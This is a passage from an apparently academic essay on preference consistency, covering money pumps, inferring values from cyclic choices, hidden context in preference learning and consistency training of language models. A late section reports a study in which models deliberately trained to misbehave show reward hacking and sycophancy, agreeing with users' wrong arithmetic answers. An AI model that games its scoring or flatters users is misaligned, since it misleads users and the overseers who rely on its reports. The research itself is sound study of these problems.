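The same method can show that a person who seems to choose in a circle is being consistent. Filipović discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome about Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. If staying at home instead of mountaineering is a different option from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, his preferences are consistent.

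However, anyone can explain away any cycle of preferences this way. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of some shares when certain others are on offer. Herb seems plainly confused, yet he is as consistent as Maurice if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different options.

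If every option's description includes its alternative, three options in three pairs become six options, each of which appears only once. Transitivity only constrains choices when an option appears in more than one comparison, so no set of choices could violate it. Someone could excuse any order effect in a language model in the same way, by treating "a when listed first" and "a when listed second" as different options. The model would pass the test, but we could infer nothing about its choices in one case from its choices in another. In *Rationality versus program-based behavior*, a reply to Gintis, Hodgson complains that the model of rational choice becomes "evacuated of much meaning" when applied to people and other organisms.

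Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might pass this test, but Herb's dislike of certain pairings would not. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule.

Filipović doubts that this can work without a theory of what is worth caring about. Suppose Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly. It isn't obvious whether feeling silly counts. If Maurice decides for himself, Herb can do the same, and almost any choices count as consistent. If someone else decides, the rules of consistency depend on what that person thinks should matter to Maurice.

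Redescription also doesn't protect Maurice from a money pump. He would pay to swap mountaineering for Rome, then Rome for home. Once he is at home, an offer of mountaineering makes staying cowardly, so he would pay again to accept it. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, like stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the exploiter knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. Filipović would rather describe options plainly and accept that transitivity is a requirement in only some kinds of decision.

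Broome's remedy is easier to apply to an AI model working for someone, because the task often determines what matters. If a user asks for the cheapest direct flight, the model can justifiably choose differently when prices change, but not when the same flights are listed in a different order. The remedy is harder to apply when the people involved want different things from the model.

### Four standards for a defect

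Veit borrows the biologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between three meanings of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists mostly ask whether a chooser reasoned well, economists whether its choices are consistent, and biologists whether those choices maximise fitness. Veit therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether gray jays that choose in a circle are irrational without saying which meaning one intends.

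A language model's choice could likewise be a defect by at least four standards:

- **The axioms.** The choice breaks a rule such as transitivity or regularity, with the options described in a way that someone can justify.
- **The training objective.** A different rule would have earned a lower loss or a higher reward in training.
- **The developer's intent.** The choice differs from what the developer wanted the model to do.
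- **The user's interest.** The choice leaves the user worse off than another available choice would have.

Satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee that a choice serves the user. Buchanan and Foster found that fitted risk aversion varied nearly fourfold across the model families they tested, enough to change which investments the models would choose. Even if each model followed its own ranking perfectly, some would take far more risk than a particular client wanted. Buchanan and Foster point out that anyone who delegates such decisions to a model also gives its preferences authority over them.

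The preferences a model is trained to satisfy can be inconsistent. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) notes that AI models used to judge other models' answers often have circular preferences, so every answer loses to some other answer. One approach is to train a model to do as well as possible against the rival answer that beats it most often. Suppose a judge always prefers answer a to b, b to c, and c to a. A model that always gives a loses every time to one that gives c. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival, counting a tie as half a win. By this objective, always giving the same answer is a defect.

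The table applies the four standards to three cases. In the first, a model changes its choice when the options swap places. In the second, a seller adds an inferior product to promote another, and the model becomes more likely to choose the promoted one. In the third, a model that would normally wait ten years for a larger payment takes a smaller, earlier one because the user needs the money within two years.

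| Case | Axioms | Training objective | Developer's intent | User's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order effect | Defect | Sound if position helped predict the right answer | Usually a defect | Defect unless the options are equally good |
| Planted decoy | Defect | Sound if third options were informative in training | Defect in a shopping agent, but wanted in a simulated shopper | Defect if the other product was better |
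| Relevant change of circumstances | Sound if the description includes the deadline | Sound if training rewarded answers that fit the request | Wanted | Wanted |

An order effect can maximise reward in training and still make a model less accurate for a user. Suppose the first-listed answer was correct in 60% of training questions. On one kind of question, the model also has weak evidence favouring the second answer by odds of 1.2 to 1. Combining the two, the first answer is correct about 56% of the time in training, so training rewards choosing it. If a user then lists the options in random order, position carries no information and the first answer is correct only about 45% of the time. The model still chooses it, so the user would get more correct answers if the model ignored position.

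Under the axioms, a menu is a set, which has no order, so choosing a from "a or b" and b from "b or a" is inconsistent because the two menus are the same. Even when two options are equally good for the user, always taking the first may be unfair to others, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter's software always lists second.

A seller who plants a decoy exploits a similar gap between training and use. Beating a third option suggests that a product is good, unless that option is just a worse copy of the product. When the seller has planted such a copy, a shift in the model's choice towards the product does harm if it overrides real evidence for the competing product. But if a company uses a model to predict how people will shop, ignoring decoys would be a defect, because people respond to them.

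With the two-year deadline, it would be a mistake to keep choosing the later payment. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, similarly argue that many departures from economists' consistency rules reflect "quite reasonable" responses to the environment. Training a model to give the same answer whatever the surrounding text would remove some order and decoy effects, but would also make the model worse at responding to deadlines.

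People can also disagree about which circumstances are relevant. When a shopper mentions wanting a treat, models choose the premium product more often. A shop that built its own assistant might intend this effect. The shopper might agree, or might have wanted the cheaper product and mentioned the treat only in passing.

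## How should values be inferred from inconsistent choices?

Whether a shopping assistant should respond to a remark about a treat depends on what the shopper wants, which the assistant may have to infer from past choices alone. Those choices are enough if they fit a single ranking. If they don't, the inference depends heavily on what the assistant assumes about the shopper.

Suppose an economist, a psychologist and an ecologist watch the same forager choose food a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 95% of the time.

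The economist fits a single-ranking model such as Bradley–Terry. Each food wins 95% of the time against one rival and 5% against the other, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each food in every pair. The economist concludes that the forager doesn't care what it eats, although its choice from any pair can be predicted correctly 95% of the time.

The psychologist tries a mixture of rankings, but the three rates add up to 2.85, and no mixture can exceed 2. The best mixture combines the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b in equal shares. Under it, the forager's favourite in each pair is still the more likely choice, but with a probability of only two-thirds, so the mixture predicts nearly seven times as many exceptions as the forager makes.

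The ecologist knows the foods and what each pair indicates about the surroundings. Foods a, b and c are those of the earlier handling-time example, with 2, 5 and 9 units of energy for 1, 3 and 6 minutes of handling. The background rate is 1.6 units per minute when the pair is a and b, 1.5 for b and c, and 1.0 for a and c. The ecologist can explain all three preferences by one steady aim, to maximize the energy gained minus what the same time would yield elsewhere.

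That explanation also predicts that two of the forager's three preferences would reverse if it learned that the background rate is always 1.45, because the net values of a, b and c would then be 0.55, 0.65 and 0.3. Neither of the other models gives any reason to expect a change.

Even the ecologist has to assume something about how often mistakes happen. The better food is ahead by 0.2 units in one pair and by 2 units in another, yet the forager picks it 95% of the time in both. In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so a forager that was right 95% of the time at the smaller gap would practically never be wrong at the larger one. The equal rates make sense only if the forager makes mistakes at a constant rate, perhaps through inattention.

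The ecologist also had to measure the background rates separately, because the choices alone don't reveal them.

### Why choices alone can't separate values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a chooser into two parts. A reward function specifies how much the chooser values each action in each situation. A planner, which contains all the chooser's skill and biases, turns those values into behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

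They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour in question. The forager's choices therefore fit all of these descriptions:

- It wants to gain energy and usually chooses well.
- It wants to lose energy and usually chooses badly.
- It wants only to take a from a and b, b from b and c, and c from a and c, and it usually succeeds.
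- It wants nothing and follows a habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that describes the forager as wanting exactly what it does, or as wanting nothing, is hardly longer than one that describes only its behaviour. Changing "wants to gain energy and chooses well" to "wants to lose energy and chooses badly" adds only two minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner.

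They also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a real person would be more complicated than these empty ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong answer.

Watching for longer doesn't help either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, notes that if two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability. Any of the four descriptions can be used to predict the forager, but helping it requires choosing between them, because one implies giving it food and another implies taking food away. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that a helper that can't rule out any reward function risks at least half of the worst possible loss, whatever policy it follows.

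An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what choosers tend to want or what counts as a mistake. An ecologist, for example, assumes that natural selection favoured animals that gained energy. People often agree about what others want and where others have gone wrong, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

This assumption is much safer for a forager choosing between foods than for people, because an animal that consistently lost energy would starve. Applying it to people would mean treating their biases as good solutions to the problems their ancestors faced. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly equate what people want with what evolution selected for.

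### What a known bias can reveal

Errors can help an observer infer a chooser's values if the observer knows how the chooser errs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards and biases, such as over-optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They measured how much probability an observer who knew the bias would assign to the correct reward function after watching some behaviour.

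In 20 small, randomly generated environments, the observer had to identify one reward function out of 64. For every type of bias except a version of loss aversion, the observer did better watching a biased chooser than a perfect one at one or more strengths of the bias. The advantage grew as the observer watched more behaviour.

Inconsistent choices can reveal more about values than perfect choices, which conceal how strong a preference is. Someone who always takes the better fruit will choose an apple over a pear whether the apple is slightly better or much better. A chooser who follows the Bradley–Terry rule takes the apple 73% of the time if its score is 1 point higher and 95% of the time if it is 3 points higher. Chan and colleagues also describe drivers merging onto a road. A driver who plans ahead stays in lane whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed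 starts to overtake.

The forager's cycle is informative in a similar way. Suppose the ecologist doesn't know how much weight the forager gives to time, and describes its value for each food as

energy − k × background rate × minutes

where a k of 1 gives the greatest net gain. Choosing a over b at a rate of 1.6 implies that k is above 0.94, and choosing c over a at a rate of 1.0 implies that it is below 1.4. If the rate had been 1.6 for every pair, a forager with a k of 1 would have ranked the foods a, b, c, and the ecologist could have concluded only that k was above 0.94. The cycle reveals more than the consistent ranking would have.

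A wrong model removes this benefit. If the ecologist mistakenly believed that the rate was 1.6 throughout, choosing c over a would imply a k below 0.88, which contradicts the choice of a over b. Chan and colleagues report that treating a systematically biased person as rational but noisy can be worse than keeping one's initial beliefs. They also found that knowing the type of bias worked better than assuming noise, even when its strength was known only roughly.

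The observers in Chan and colleagues' study had an advantage that nobody has with real people, because the researchers built the choosers and knew the right answers. Chan and colleagues explain that a test on real people would first require establishing what those people valued, which needs assumptions about their biases. Their result shows what an observer could gain from a correct theory of a chooser's mistakes, but it doesn't show how to find such a theory.

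### When the learner can't see the context

AI developers often infer values from many people's comparisons of options. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects those comparisons but is missing from the data, such as who made them or which standard they applied. They proved that if each pair of options is equally common in such data, a Bradley–Terry model trained on it ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

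Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. Sixty rank them a, b, c, and the other 40 rank them b, c, a.

| Answer | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learner ranks b first, although 60% of the raters prefer a to b. Without c, it would rank a first. Including c, which is no rater's favourite, therefore reverses the learned order of a and b, even though every rater follows a fixed ranking.

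The learned order can also be wrong about average value. Suppose the 60 raters value a, b and c at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40 value them at 1, 3 and 2. Then a has by far the highest average, at 6.4, compared with 1.8 for b and 0.8 for c. The majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair, but the learner still ranks b first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly.

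Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The Bradley–Terry model does recover that order when the context acts like the same kind of random noise on every option.

They therefore propose estimating a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. In one test, half of the comparisons came from people judging helpfulness and half from people judging harmlessness, but the learner's data didn't label which were which. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated value with the helpfulness data alone and 77% with the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% with both, and that drop is a sign of hidden context.

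The ranges were useful only with the cautious rule of judging each answer by the low end of its range. A standard learner scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of test prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One version of the new method did so for 32% of the prompts without the rule and 13% with it. The rule barely changed how well that version judged helpfulness.

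This method still couldn't explain the forager's choices, because it assumes the hidden context varies in the same way for every pair, which makes it another mixture of rankings. The sum of 2.85 is therefore evidence that either the context changes with the pair, as the ecologist believes, or the forager isn't using rankings at all.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

Economists have a similar problem when they try to work out what is good for people. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that avoids guessing what someone really wants. It counts x as better than y for a person only if that person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the criterion doesn't rank them.

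If we ignore the forager's occasional slips and assume that it takes a when all three foods are available, then by this criterion a is better for it than b, and b is better than c. But the forager takes c when only a and c are available, and a when b is there too, so neither a nor c is better than the other. The criterion therefore removes the cycle but offers no advice about a and c, although the ecologist can say which is better in each situation.

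If a criterion ranks one option above another only when people never choose the other way, one reversal caused by a strange presentation is enough to leave the options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. But the analysts must then decide what counts as a misunderstanding, which brings back the problem of separating values from mistakes.

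Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, doubts that inconsistent choices conceal a true preference. Suppose someone wins a competition and can choose between €100 and a 50–50 chance of €250 or nothing. They may take the gamble if they think of both prizes as gains, but refuse it if they think of the €100 as already theirs. Sugden argues that neither way of thinking is the correct one, so it is a mistake to ask which choice shows the true preference and which is biased.

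The standard theory of rational choice requires a person's choices to follow a consistent ordering of the options, but many such orderings are possible. If someone's choices fit none of them, the theory doesn't identify which one they should have followed.

Sugden applies this to a method for health surveys that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker published in 2001. People's answers in these surveys depend on whether the question asks for a probability or a state of health. The method estimates how much each person overweights losses and distorts probabilities, then recalculates their values with both effects removed.

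Sugden thinks this makes more sense as "regularisation" than as debiasing, which assumes that the result is what the person wanted all along. In regularisation, a public body has to divide a budget somehow, so it builds a consistent set of values that stays close to people's choices. On this view, the people in the survey have made no mistake, and the public body is responsible for its choice of standard.

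This is convincing for the €100 prize, where the two descriptions contain the same information and nothing outside the choices favours either. It is less convincing for the forager, because the ecologist can measure the food and the background rates and predict what the forager will do when they change. When an aim keeps predicting choices in new conditions, there is better reason to think the chooser values it than there is for a score invented to fit past choices.

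### Models that let the menu matter

A modeller can let an option's score depend on what else is available, instead of labelling some choices as mistakes. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, give an example in which option a has a base score of 0.1 and gains 0.6 when b is present and 0.4 when c is present. Option b has a base score of 0.2 and gains nothing from a, 0.6 from c and 0.7 from a fourth option, d. When the options are a, b and c, a beats b by 1.1 to 0.8. If d replaces c, a gains nothing from d, and b beats a by 0.9 to 0.7.

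The most general model of this kind gives each option x in a menu S its own score, u(x, S), and predicts

P(x from S) = exp(u(x, S)) / Σ exp(u(y, S))

where the sum runs over every option y in the menu. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, point out that this can reproduce any choice rates at all, because a modeller can set each score to the logarithm of the rate. It fits the forager's cycle perfectly, and would fit the opposite cycle just as well. It predicts nothing about a menu nobody has tested.

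Zhang and colleagues limit how many options in their model can jointly affect another option's score. At the first level, each other option separately raises or lowers the score, which is enough to produce a decoy effect. At the next level, pairs of other options can also have a joint effect, which the researchers use to represent the compromise effect. With ten options, the unrestricted model has 4,097 independent parameters, a model limited to the first level has 89, and a single-ranking model has nine.

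But that limit doesn't constrain the model when every menu contains two options, because the first level gives each pair its own adjustment and can therefore already fit any set of pairwise rates, including the forager's cycle. Most studies of AI preferences use only pairs, so their data can't test a model like this unless the modeller ties the adjustments to measurable features of the options. A fair test would be to fit the model to choices from some menus and use it to predict choices from others.

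Predicting choices successfully wouldn't settle what the chooser values. If a decoy raises an option's score, the decoy may have provided information, drawn attention to one attribute, or made the option more satisfying to choose, and the model would represent all three effects with the same positive number.

### What does this mean for an AI model's values?

Unlike biologists studying birds, researchers studying language models can ask the same question repeatedly from an identical starting point, change one word, and read the probability of each answer. This gives them better records of behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes a perfect record, so someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake.

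A model can learn to value something that merely accompanied the reward in training, just as human goals can differ from what evolution selected for. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model values whatever its training rewarded. If a model has only learned to predict text, the explanation that it aims to predict text fits any choice it makes, unless someone has measured the text it was trained on.

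Four approaches remain, and different evidence favours each.

| Approach | Evidence in its favour | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Treat inconsistency as noise | Cycles fade with more trials or less random sampling, and the ranking survives new wording and order | A predictable chooser can look indifferent |
| Condition on context | A named circumstance shifts choices in a direction predicted beforehand, including on new questions | With enough freedom, context can explain anything |
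| Fit several rankings | The rates obey the limits for a mixture, and the same rankings appear in other evidence | Confusion can look like a set of values |
| Attribute no value | Swapping the order or rewording the question reverses the choice, and nothing else predicts it | A poor test can miss a real preference |

Treating inconsistency as noise works best for options that are far apart in value, such as receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning with Logic* that models that repeated their answers more reliably also had fewer preference cycles, as we would expect if inconsistency were noise. But Chawla and colleagues found large excess inconsistency in some moral dilemmas, and averaging those answers may discard important information.

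Conditioning on context makes sense when the researcher can say in advance why a circumstance should matter. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 chose a larger, later payment over a smaller, earlier one when there was no deadline, whichever option was listed first, but chose the smaller one when only the next few years mattered. A researcher who pooled these answers would report a weak preference for waiting, while one who recorded the deadline would report that the model takes the larger payment when it will arrive in time to be useful.

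Changing the conditions can also reveal sensitivities that are hard to defend. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, had 20 models choose between gambles and found substantial, systematic violations of transitivity in many of them. They varied the number format, the randomness setting and, for 12 of the models, whether they showed the model its ten most recent choices. If a model's choice changes because a probability appears as a percentage instead of a fraction, the earlier choice is poor evidence of a value. A change that occurs after the model is shown its earlier choices might come from seeking variety, so the researcher should check whether it follows a pattern.

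Fitting several rankings makes most sense when they correspond to something outside the fitted choices. When Chawla and colleagues applied their method to people's answers about runaway cars, a ranking that gave priority to children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the comparisons, and one that gave priority to doctors and executives accounted for 26%. People do disagree about whom to protect, so these rankings are believable. To check the rankings fitted to language models' choices, the researchers suggest looking for matching themes in a model's written reasoning or internal activity, but nobody has done this yet.

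If the rankings are real, averaging them can mislead users, who receive only one answer at a time. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B looked similar on average, although some of their component rankings disagreed. Two users could therefore get conflicting advice from models that looked similar in an evaluation.

Factual questions can help test whether inconsistent choices reflect values, because values play no part in the answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required several components for questions about half-lives as well as for moral dilemmas, so its moral components may reflect confusion. Gemma 3 12B's answers required a second component only for the moral dilemmas, so that component is more likely to reflect a value, though it is hard to interpret.

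Saying that a model has no settled preference between two options is different from saying that it is indifferent. An indifferent chooser should switch decisively if one option gets slightly better. In one example, a child choosing between a bicycle and a pony still hesitates after the shopkeeper adds a bell to the bicycle, so the child isn't indifferent. GPT-4o gave mixed results when choosing between a car and $3,000, but took $10,000 over the car every time. A researcher could test whether it was indifferent at $3,000 by raising the sum in much smaller steps. If its choice stayed unstable over a wide range of sums, the researcher should report no settled preference for that range.

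These approaches can apply to different parts of the same model. A sensible report would list the preferences that survive changes of order, labels and wording, say which circumstances change the others and how, and leave the rest undecided. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, and it suits language models because researchers can specify which changes shouldn't matter. But the criterion's "never" is too strict for a chooser with random answers, so researchers should set a threshold, such as 90%, before looking at the data.

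A developer who needs a complete ranking can still construct one, but should present it as a decision about how the model ought to choose rather than a discovery about what the model values. Sugden makes a similar argument about public policy.

### Should developers train models to be consistent?

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack (2026)* calls it a key problem that models behave differently when prompts differ only in framing, style or surrounding context. Consistency training is meant to fix this. In one common version, developers record a model's answer to a plain question, add a misleading remark to the prompt, and train the model to give the same answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks (2025)* compares this approach with alternatives such as training on desirable answers written by experts or older models.

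This kind of training rewards a model for ignoring the added text, whether or not the text is useful. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested four versions on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B" as the added text. All four versions made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much. When both kinds of hint were tested on the same questions, the two drops differed by at most seven percentage points.

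The training data partly explain this. Only about 20% of the hints in training were correct, which is no better than random guessing among four answers, so a model that learned to ignore them had adapted well to its training. The experiment therefore leaves open whether models can learn to tell good hints from bad ones. But using training targets that depended on whether the hint was correct mostly weakened the resistance to wrong hints without making it more selective.

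Training a model to be consistent can also strengthen its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored. But they more often increased sycophancy, in this case agreeing with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

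Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses behaviour that changes easily between prompts and reinforces behaviour that is stable. Their further tests suggest that much of the reduction came from training models on their own answers, even without selecting the consistent ones. Under either explanation, a model that has become more consistent hasn't necessarily acquired better values.

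Developers can also clean the data before training. Liu and colleagues estimate one ranking from conflicting comparisons, generate new comparisons that follow it, and train a model on those. They report that this makes models more consistent without reducing their agreement with people, and that the models then perform better when used in sorting algorithms. This clearly helps if the conflicts were errors, but if they came from raters with different needs, as with the Pell Grant, cleaning removes the evidence of those differences.

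The forager would get less energy if it followed any fixed ranking. The ranking b, c, a loses the least, 0.2 units each time a and b appear together, while a, b, c loses 2 units each time a and c appear together. An economist who treated the cycle as a fault and trained the forager out of it would therefore leave the forager with less food.

The case for training is strongest when the change in the prompt carries no information, as when software lists options in random order. When the change is sometimes relevant, developers would need to train and test models on examples where the answer should change and examples where it shouldn't.

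Training for consistency also makes a model's values harder to infer. If developers fine-tune a model until its answers fit one ranking, a good fit may show only that the training worked. Researchers should therefore measure the model's choices before and after such training, including under conditions the training didn't cover. Gupta and colleagues, for example, put every hint before the question during training. When they moved the hints to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints.
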